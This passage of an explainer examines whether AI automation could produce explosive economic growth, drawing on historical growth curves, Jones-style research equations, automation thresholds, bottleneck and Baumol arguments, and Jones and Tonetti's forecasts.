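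To tell smooth acceleration from a series of jumps, we can check whether growth was already speeding up before industrialization. Garfinkel fitted a curve to population estimates up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero means steady growth, while any positive exponent implies growth that accelerates to infinity in finite time. The range includes both, so these data can't settle whether growth was already accelerating.

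In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defends the view that growth accelerated smoothly, though he agrees that the early data are poor. He argues that a model with a series of jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He adds that the growth rate rose gradually from 1500 onwards, the only period with fairly good figures, and that a model with three fixed growth rates fits this period badly. Garfinkel replies that a transition spread over centuries would also look gradual. Part of the early rise may also have been a one-off, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed Europe and Asia to feed more people.

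Christiano's concession about the data matters because one plausible error in a single population estimate is enough to remove the main evidence that growth sped up between farming and industry. By Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth accelerated from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher than Kremer's, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows slightly instead.

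### Where the ancient numbers come from

Errors of that size are likely. Kremer and Roodman both took most of their population figures from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, whose methods Guinnane (2021) examines in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. McEvedy and Jones give populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, though their evidence was a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on. They have England gaining exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century, and they assume the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries.

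The compilers also chose some figures to fit a curve. They defended their total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. A curve fitted to such numbers may therefore reflect the compilers' assumptions. Kremer had considered this problem and argued that filling gaps with exponential growth would hide hyperbolic growth, since it makes growth look steadier than it was. That is true within each gap, but a low total for the year 1 makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it, which helps the case for acceleration.

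Checking one dataset against another doesn't help much. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, but Roodman notes that researchers in this field have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman also tested the effect of raising or lowering the old figures, but that test moves them all in the same direction, and the calculation above shows that the danger is a single figure being wrong.

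The broad contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth still holds. But the figures can't show the shape of the rise in between, so they can't establish that it was hyperbolic.

### What survives if the curve was never smooth

Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson to write the Open Philanthropy report, addressed Garfinkel's objection in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Karnofsky still thinks the data fit an acceleration reasonably well, but also considers the possibility that growth rose in steps instead. In that case, growth has already jumped more than once, so it could jump again. Hanson's growth modes, one attempt to project the next jump, also allow for an explosion this century. The theoretical case that AI could speed up growth doesn't depend on the ancient data, though Karnofsky admits that it loses some support without them.

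Garfinkel largely agrees. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, that evidence alone should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on the forecaster's prior. But this estimate has no time limit, so a jump in the year 5000 would count.

If growth follows a hyperbola, the economy's own size causes the explosion, and the curve gives its date. A forecaster who believes growth rose in steps instead therefore mainly loses that date and that cause. Karnofsky concedes that steps may follow no pattern, so such a forecaster needs a separate reason to expect AI to cause the next one soon.

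### What a good fit proves

Taken literally, Roodman's model implies a chance of about 1 in $10^{69}$ that output never becomes infinite. Roodman doesn't believe this figure, and no one should, because it accounts for random shocks but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman's simulations also account for errors in the estimated parameters, but they don't allow for that possibility either. Since infinite output is impossible, the equation must fail before the date when it predicts it, whether that is 2047 or another year. We can't tell from the fit whether the equation will fail when growth reaches 300% or has already failed at 3%.

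One of Roodman's own simulations shows how little a model's fit to past growth constrains future growth. The simulation adds natural resources that production uses up. Output grows very slowly for thousands of years and then accelerates sharply, much as it did in history, but the boom exhausts the resources and output collapses to zero. Someone who had seen only the years before the peak could not have distinguished this path from one leading to lasting explosive growth.

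Garfinkel adds a more general reason for caution. When something has recently started growing much faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits the data, because it is flat for a long time and then steep. But the faster growth often comes from a single change, after which growth settles at a new rate. In those cases, extending the hyperbola gives the wrong forecast, even though it fits the past data well.

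A curve fitted to past growth is more informative when the mechanism behind it is known, because a forecaster can check whether that mechanism still works. In Kremer's model, more people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people. The second effect no longer holds in rich countries, where higher incomes now go with fewer births. Kremer's theory therefore implies that growth should have stopped accelerating, which is roughly what has happened. Acceleration could resume if output could again be used to increase the number of minds, whether human or artificial.

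## Why growth models predict an explosion when machines replace labour

Economists call an input accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because people can use some output to build more of them. In a poor farming society labour is accumulable too, since more food keeps more people alive. When enough of a model's inputs are accumulable, its growth speeds up without any outside cause. The theoretical case for explosive growth is that labour was accumulable for most of history, stopped being so in the late nineteenth century, and would become so again if machines could do what workers do.

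### Doubling the inputs

If a country copied all its factories, along with the machines and workers inside, its output would double. It wouldn't have to copy its technology, because the new factories could use the same designs as the old ones. Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of firms can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine such as a lathe. Paul Romer made this property central to growth theory in 1990. If the country also doubled its level of technology, its output would more than double, an example of increasing returns.

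In the simplest example, capital is the only input, output is $Y = K^{1.2}$, and people reinvest a fixed share of output. When capital doubles, output and investment both rise 2.3-fold. Investment has then grown more than capital, so capital's growth rate is 15% higher, and it rises by another 15% with each further doubling. If the exponent were below 1, the growth rate would fall with each doubling.

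In the production function $Y = AK^{0.3}L^{0.7}$, the exponents on technology, capital and labour add up to 2. Without labour, they add up to 1.3. Although that is still more than 1, growth doesn't keep accelerating when only capital and technology can be accumulated, because technology is much harder to accumulate than machines.

### Why lasting growth needs ever more researchers

A factory can go on making identical lathes, but nobody can discover the same thing twice. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

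$$\dot A = \delta S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $\dot A$ is the yearly improvement in technology, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their basic productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent $\phi$ captures the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. If $\phi$ is 1, a given research effort raises technology by the same percentage every year. If it is below 1, the percentage falls as technology advances, so ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

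$$g_A = \frac{\delta S^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate $n$, the top grows at $\lambda n$ and the bottom at $(1-\phi)g_A$. Setting them equal gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

The share of people who do research can't rise above 100%, so in the long run $n$ can't exceed population growth. Lasting growth in technology, and so in output per person, is therefore proportional to population growth. If population stops growing, growth in output per person slows toward zero. Economists call this a semi-endogenous model because research drives growth within the model but population is set outside it.

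The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing productivity growth by the number of researchers, both for the whole United States and for particular industries and products. US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

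With $\lambda$ set to 1, their estimate of $\phi$ for the whole economy is about −2.1. A research workforce that grows by 4% a year can sustain technological growth of 1.3% a year, but one that grows by 0.5% can sustain only 0.16%. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is the ultimate source of the steady economic growth since 1900. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, he leans towards expecting slower economic growth this century if advanced AI doesn't arrive.

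### When machines do all the work

Now suppose machines replace people in both production and research. Output is $Y = AK$, with no labour in it. People, or machines acting for them, reinvest a share $s$ of output. Leaving out wear and tear, and choosing units so that $\delta$ is 1, the equations are

$$\dot K = sAK, \qquad \dot A = K^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Capital grows at the rate $sA$, which stays constant only if technology, $A$, stops improving. The machines keep doing research, so technology keeps improving and constant growth is impossible, whatever the value of $\phi$.

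When ideas get harder to find, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. If technology grows at a rate $cA$, proportional to its own level, that growth rate must itself rise at the rate $cA$. By the second equation, it rises at $\lambda sA - (1-\phi)cA$. Setting the two equal gives $c = \lambda s/(2-\phi)$. Technology then follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. Lowering $\phi$ from 0.5 to −2.1 divides the growth rate at any given level of technology by 2.7, but the curve is still a hyperbola.

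The table shows a few periods. Technology and the stock of machines both start at 1, and a fifth of output goes into new machines. Technology improves by $0.1K/A$ per period, so $\phi$ is −1 and doubling technology cuts the percentage gain from a given research effort to a quarter. In the first period, machines increase by 0.2 and technology by 0.1, which raises output to 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. The last column shows growth when a constant number of people do the research and contribute labour to production, with the exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 used above.

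| Period | Technology | Machines | Output | Growth with machines only | Growth with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 32% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 34% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.42 | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 2.30 | 3.38 | 40% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.62 | 2.98 | 4.83 | 43% | 10% |

The forecast depends on the length of a period. If a period is one year, growth is above 30% from the start. If it is ten years, growth starts at just under 3% a year and takes more than 180 years to reach 30%. So the algebra guarantees acceleration, but growth will be explosive this century only if an economy of machines can reproduce itself quickly.

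### One theory for both trends

Davidson argues that the same theory can account for both the long acceleration of gross world product and the steady growth at the frontier. As long as more people meant more ideas and more ideas fed more people, as in Kremer's model, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, so growth sped up. From about 1880, in the demographic transition, families in the industrial countries had fewer children even as incomes rose. More output now made people richer without increasing their number, which ended this feedback. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising, but it stopped accelerating.

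AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback loop, because a society could turn output into more AI systems much as a farming society turned it into more people. A forecaster therefore has reason to extend the steady trend, perhaps with growth slowing, for as long as people do the work. The accelerating trend becomes relevant again once machines can do it.

This is a better argument for explosive growth than any curve fitted to the past, because it explains why such curves have overestimated growth since 1960. It also depends on more assumptions. Falling births must have ended the earlier acceleration, and machines must be able to take over enough of both production and research. Machines must also make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and the new feedback loop must run quickly.

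### Did falling births end the acceleration?

Davidson's tests with several growth models suggest that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because births fell, rather than because ideas became much harder to find. When population kept responding to output, growth in the models kept accelerating through the century, despite the diminishing returns that researchers have measured. When births fell, acceleration ended even if ideas got harder to find much more slowly. These results depend on the models being roughly right.

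The good fit to both periods doesn't test the theory independently, because theorists who wanted a single model for all of history already knew that births had fallen and that growth had levelled off. They added a mechanism to match those facts, which lowers births once people are rich enough or once technology advances fast enough. Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a one-off change around the industrial revolution. In one of them, growth rises once, as production moves away from methods that depend on a fixed supply of land.

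If that rival account is correct, the forecast loses its historical support, but the algebra of the machine economy still holds. Davidson also takes models that economists built only to explain growth since 1900 and changes them so that capital can replace labour very effectively. These models too then predict explosive growth for reasonable parameter values. The forecast therefore depends more on what machines can do than on what happened in 1880.

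### How much of the work machines must do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones (who reviewed Davidson's report) distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In the other, which they call a singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

If machines do all of production while technology improves at a steady rate, growth explodes without a singularity. If machines do all the research but people still produce the goods, and output depends only on labour and technology, the model has a singularity when $\phi$ is above zero. The economy-wide estimate of $\phi$ is −2.1, far below that threshold. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of such models by Trammell and Korinek, similarly finds that fully automating production raises growth dramatically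 in many models, but that automating research may not do so by itself.

An explosion can also occur when machines do only part of the work. Let $\alpha$ be the share of production tasks that machines do, $\beta$ their share of research tasks, and $\sigma$ the strength with which technology raises output. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity follows if

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\phi} > 1$$

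The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves by 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises by 1%. If their product exceeds 1, each round of the feedback loop produces a larger percentage increase than the last. The published proof contained an error, which Trammell found and repaired. Charles Jones (2026) gives a neater proof, by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

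Their example sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\phi$ all to one half, so any $\sigma$ above one half is enough to make the model explode. The next table sets $\sigma$ to 1 and compares that mild value of $\phi$ with the economy-wide estimate. The model explodes wherever the product is above 1.

| Production tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | Product if $\phi$ is 0.5 | Product if $\phi$ is −2.1 |
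|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 100% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 80% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

If machines do the same share of production as of research, the tipping point is a share of 33% in the mild case and 76% with the economy-wide estimate. As machines approach 100% of production, the product grows without limit for any value of $\phi$, as long as machines also do some of the research.

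The formula also covers land and raw materials, which would stay scarce in an economy without workers. If they contribute 10% of production and machines contribute the other 90% and do all the research, the product is 3.2 even when $\phi$ is −2.1. Natural resources would have to contribute about a third of production to prevent the explosion.

These calculations favour partial automation because they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which plentiful machines can make up for scarce labour. If the elasticity is below 1, any essential task that people still do becomes a bottleneck, and only complete automation produces the explosion. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural assumption for research, partly because with an elasticity above 1, ordinary investment would produce explosive growth even without further automation.

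### When harder ideas stop the loop

Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. When $\phi$ is −2.1, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as much research as the one before. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last.

Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they design, so every doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of their work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised this example in 1985, and Ord (2026) uses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a broader study of AI systems that improve their successors.

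If each doubling needs 15% more research than the last, the total rises only to 4.7 years. If each needs 8.6 times as much, the second doubling takes 8.6 years and the third takes 37, so progress keeps slowing. The findings of Bloom and his colleagues therefore rule out an explosion from faster research alone if the returns are as poor as in the economy as a whole. They don't rule one out in a field like chip design, at least on this simple arithmetic, though Ord points out that Moore's law has also needed growing amounts of capital, which Solomonoff's example ignores. They also don't rule out an explosion in the full machine economy, where output also pays for ever more machines to do the research.

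It is also unclear whether new ideas would get harder to find for AI at the same rate as for people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. One is that human researchers must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge might avoid. The other is that the easy discoveries are running out, and if so, AI would face the same problem.

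Software may be the easiest place to start such a loop, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With the number of chips fixed, the AI workforce is proportional to software efficiency $A$, and Charles Jones's research equation becomes

$$\dot A = \text{constant}\times A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

Growth explodes if $\lambda+\phi$ is above 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of sectors in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. It combines this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity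 within six years.

That is a striking result for so little automation outside software, but the date deserves little weight. Near the threshold, a small difference in returns determines whether growth explodes or fizzles out, and Ord notes that measurements of AI progress are too rough to tell which to expect. More efficient software also may not lead to many more goods. If physical tasks are essential to production, even an unlimited supply of intelligence does little to raise output directly, as Aghion and colleagues argue. It would have to raise output indirectly, by speeding up the invention of better ways to do physical work.

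The equations also rest on the assumption that firms would use the extra research capacity well. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is safe, and combining distant ones, which is risky but can lead to larger advances. In their model, AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious at first as AI does more of the research, then retreat to small improvements. Growth in knowledge can then rise and later fall, or it can keep rising because inventions come more often.

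Bazzichi and colleagues cite one piece of evidence that fits this worry. Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has narrowed by about 5%. The narrowing is small compared with the rise in output, and the number of papers is a poor measure of the size of the discoveries in them. The model is a reason to doubt that more research will always bring proportionally more progress, but it does not yet justify expecting AI to slow growth.

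### How fast the loop can turn

In continuous equations, each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, someone first has to train the new AI model or build the new chip factory. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite stretch of time, so nothing reaches infinity however large each improvement is. The machine economy above, for example, never reaches infinite output in periods of fixed length, but the continuous version of the same equations does after about 13.5 periods. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 2, 1, ½ and so on add up to 4, but 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have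 no finite total, even though they also shrink towards zero.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes over research, settle at a fast but steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The paper is about AI capabilities, not gross world product, but the same reasoning applies to any loop that includes factories.

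Forecasters of explosive growth can accept all this, because growth of 30% a year doesn't require a singularity. It does require a feedback loop whose cycles are short enough or productive enough. Output has to rise by 30% per cycle if a cycle takes a year, but almost 14-fold if it takes ten years because mines and power stations are slow to build.

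## Bottlenecks, and what past automation says about them

An economy run entirely by machines can grow explosively because the supply of workers doesn't limit it. Real economies would probably depend on some workers for a long time. People may still have to rewire old buildings, calm confused patients or close deals. Some economists call such bottlenecks weak links. How much they limit output depends on how well plentiful tasks can substitute for scarce ones, and on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

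### Half the tasks, then three quarters

The elasticity of substitution, written $\varepsilon$, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to a second task, and firms respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to the second, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

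For an economy with many equally important tasks, a standard formula is

$$Y = \left(\text{average of } y_i^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

where $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. At 0.5 both exponents are −1, so $1/Y$ is simply the average of all the $1/y_i$.

If people do one unit of every task, output is 1. If machines then do half the tasks in unlimited amounts, $1/y_i$ falls to zero for those tasks, the average across all tasks falls to a half, and output doubles. The displaced workers can then move to the other half, where each task gets twice as many people. The average falls to a quarter, and output is four times its starting level. If machines do three quarters of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people and output rises sixteenfold.

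In general, automating a share $\beta$ of the tasks multiplies output by at most $(1/(1-\beta))^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$, if nothing else changes. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Share of tasks automated | $\varepsilon$ = 0 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.3 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
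| 75% | 4 times | 5.7 times | 7.2 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 18 times | 27 times | 100 times | 2,154 times |

Output can come close to these figures even if machines' capacity is limited. With three quarters of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the work machines do raises output 14-fold, but a tenfold increase raises it only sevenfold.

The growth rate implied by a sixteenfold rise in output depends on how long the rise takes. Over 20 years, it is about 15% a year. Over a century, it is 2.8% a year, which would not stand out on a chart of US history. The elasticity and the final level of automation are the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to the pace.

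### Clancy's assembly line

In a debate with Besiroglu, Clancy used a model of this kind, from Aghion and colleagues, to explain how a century of automation could leave growth unchanged. Clancy applied the model to research instead of production. Inventing new technology takes an enormous number of tasks, and researchers can't skip any of them, which amounts to an elasticity of zero. The slowest tasks therefore set the pace. If machines do half the tasks instantly, progress is no faster when the displaced researchers go home, but it is twice as fast when they retrain and help with the other half.

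Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. This frees 1% of the researchers, so each task that people still do gets about 1% more researchers. Suppose also that research keeps getting harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to keep technology advancing at the same pace. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%.

Clancy chose both numbers so that they would cancel. The model therefore shows that steady growth is compatible with steady automation, but not that steady growth was inevitable. The result is less of a coincidence if research gets harder because of past discoveries, and not just because time passes, since faster progress then makes research get harder more quickly. Growth settles at twice the rate of automation, whatever that rate is. Growth of 20% a year would then require machines to take over 10% of the remaining tasks every year, enough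 to automate three quarters of the tasks left at the start in about 13 years.

Clancy therefore thinks growth will become explosive only if automation speeds up a lot or becomes complete. Otherwise people will keep moving to work that machines can't yet do, as dockworkers and human computers did, and growth will stay about where it is.

### Besiroglu's case that AI is different

Besiroglu expects AI to automate work faster than earlier machines did, and to automate all of it. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them to benefit. AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces with fewer changes. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine for its job, whereas adding computing power can make one AI model better at many tasks. Computing power grows with investment, and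 the amount used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. Besiroglu expected the computing power needed for 90% of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after that needed for the first 20%.

At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share of work from 20% to 90% multiplies output by up to 64. Over 30 years, that is growth of 15% a year, before counting any speed-up in research. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth is about 10% a year. Besiroglu's timetable therefore implies very fast growth even though people still do a tenth of the work, but this effect alone doesn't bring growth to 20% a year.

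Besiroglu also argued that bottlenecks limit output less than Clancy's assembly line suggests, and that automating three quarters of all tasks could raise output by "one or two orders of magnitude" even if AI could never do the rest. By the formula above, a tenfold rise requires an elasticity of about 0.4 and a hundredfold rise about 0.7. Part of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about the size of the elasticity, and the estimates below suggest that Besiroglu's upper figure is too high.

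Clancy answered that none of this is new. Firms could always build more machines, and rising wages have always given people a reason to automate expensive jobs. Research spending rose as a result, but growth didn't speed up. Clancy also listed obstacles that more intelligence may not remove quickly. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn a trade at an apprentice's pace because nobody has recorded the data it needs. Audiences want human performers, regulators want clinical trials, and much clever work in politics and advertising only cancels out rivals' work.

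Besiroglu had a reasonable reply to some of these. A company that now launches one rocket and redesigns it after it fails could launch dozens of designs at once, and better simulations could replace some tests. A raw material could stop growth only if it were vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort couldn't raise its supply tenfold. But Clancy claimed that the obstacles add up, with each holding back different industries, and answering them one at a time doesn't refute that.

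The historical record supports Clancy's point that automating a large part of the economy over a century doesn't by itself speed up growth. But it can't show what would happen if the same amount of automation took 20 years, because that has never happened.

### Why spending moves to whatever stays scarce

A related argument is about prices. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper. If people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, they spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on everything else. GDP statistics weight each industry's growth by its share of spending, so the fastest-improving industries count for less and less. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

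Farming is the standard example. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes Benjamin Jones on a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester in 2018. Corn became far cheaper, but the effect on GDP was modest. The essay concludes that if productivity grows by 100% a year in one industry and not at all in another, overall productivity growth will eventually fall to zero.

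That follows whenever the elasticity is below 1, but the economy can grow a great deal first. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, workers move freely between tasks, and productivity doubles every year in half of all tasks but never improves in the other half.

| Year | Growth in that year | Share of spending on the fast half at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 41% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
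| 10 | 2.5% | 3% |

By the tenth year the Baumol effect has brought growth back to normal, but output has risen 3.8-fold, an average of 14% a year over the decade. The effect is therefore a strong argument against permanent explosive growth when people still do some tasks, but a weaker one against a burst lasting ten or twenty years. It doesn't apply under full automation, because there is then no slow half of the economy for spending to move to.

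Besiroglu also replied that as automated work gets cheaper, the remaining work takes a growing share of spending, which increases the reward for automating it. When someone automates a bottleneck, all the productivity it was holding back becomes usable at once. A tight bottleneck could therefore delay an explosion and then make it more sudden. This depends on the last tasks being difficult but not impossible to automate, and on customers not wanting a person to do them.

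Computers offer a test of how strong the Baumol effect has been. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income going to owners of computers should have risen sharply. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, because computers got cheaper faster than they were applied to new tasks. AI could reverse this pattern if it is applied to new tasks quickly enough, as computers briefly were in the 1990s.

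### Inferring the future from 70 years of machines

Those income figures come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), the most detailed attempt to measure how much bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation, estimate how that process worked in the United States from 1950 to 2023, and project it forward.

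In this model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper. The switch adds almost nothing to output, since both cost the same at that point. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people mostly don't.

To estimate how fast this happened, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. No such statistics exist, so they asked ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to rate how far firms had automated each one in various years. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

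The next step uses the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but those include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. At 0.3, moving workers out of 1.7% of their tasks each year and into the others raises their effective productivity by about 2.4% a year. The measured rise was 2.3%, which leaves almost nothing for people getting better at their work or for any other source of productivity growth.

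The remaining productivity growth must then come from better machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the measured quantities of labour and capital, grew 1.2% a year. Machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for this growth. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

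This calculation also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. The assumption is plausible. ChatGPT's ratings are a bigger worry, because if the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

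### What the model predicts

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, and machines gradually take over that work too. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to further automation. They run the model at two speeds.

At the first speed, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and growth accelerates so slowly that few people would notice. In the January version, output is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, and growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve. But the paths look the same until about 2100, so we could learn little from this century's growth about which path the economy was on.

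At the other speed, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the US computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones (2026) raises the 2040 figure to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from a talk in May.

The paper's fast case reaches double-digit growth within 15 years, although people often cite the paper as evidence against explosive growth. The fast and slow cases use the same elasticity but differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore in how fast machines take over tasks. As in the condition from Aghion and colleagues, growth explodes if a 1% rise in research spending eventually raises output by more than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put the response at 0.95% for private business and 2.06% for computers. By their approximation,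 the tipping point is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, and ChatGPT's ratings imply 1.7%. These rates are too close to tell whether growth ever explodes in the slow case. It is more certain that an explosion would take many decades, because growth builds up very slowly near the tipping point.

The paper's most quoted examples make bottlenecks look tighter than the full model does. Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would add only 2% to output. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would add less than 1%, and doing all cognitive work for free, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, would add less than a fifth. But these calculations assume that every displaced worker stays idle. If the cognitive workers all moved to physical jobs, with no extra machines to help them, the same formula gives a gain of nearly a half. Many would be bad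 at those jobs, so the actual gain is probably somewhere between these two figures.

### How much of this is about AI

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that "there is nothing particularly 'AI' about the model". A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to break the pattern, because the data come from before any such break.

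Coey suggests several changes to the model. Researchers could aim their work at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model a new idea helps with all tasks according to a fixed pattern. AI could improve AI in particular, which a single stock of ideas can't represent. It could also make research more productive by finding and combining earlier work, so the parameters of the research equation might change. Separate investment could increase the number of digital workers. Machines could also help people do the remaining tasks better, instead of only replacing people.

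Some of these would change the forecast more than others. The model already lets machines replace people completely in the tasks machines can do, so calling some machines digital workers makes little difference unless they spread to new tasks faster. Firms have always aimed research at expensive bottlenecks, as Clancy pointed out, so the measured automation rate already includes the results. AI's effect on research is harder to dismiss. Data from 1950 to 2023 can't show whether AI makes discoveries easier, and the computer case, which Jones and Tonetti included in the version they released later that month, just uses the speed of an earlier machine.

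Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, assuming that robots will match a typical human worker around 2030. Once they do, the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering, since the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy. Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies that such robots are at least a decade further off. The post's evidence is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which Bayesian Investor assumes will carry over to physical ones. That assumption most needs support, but if it is right, most of the gap between the forecasts disappears.

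### Five conditions for double-digit growth

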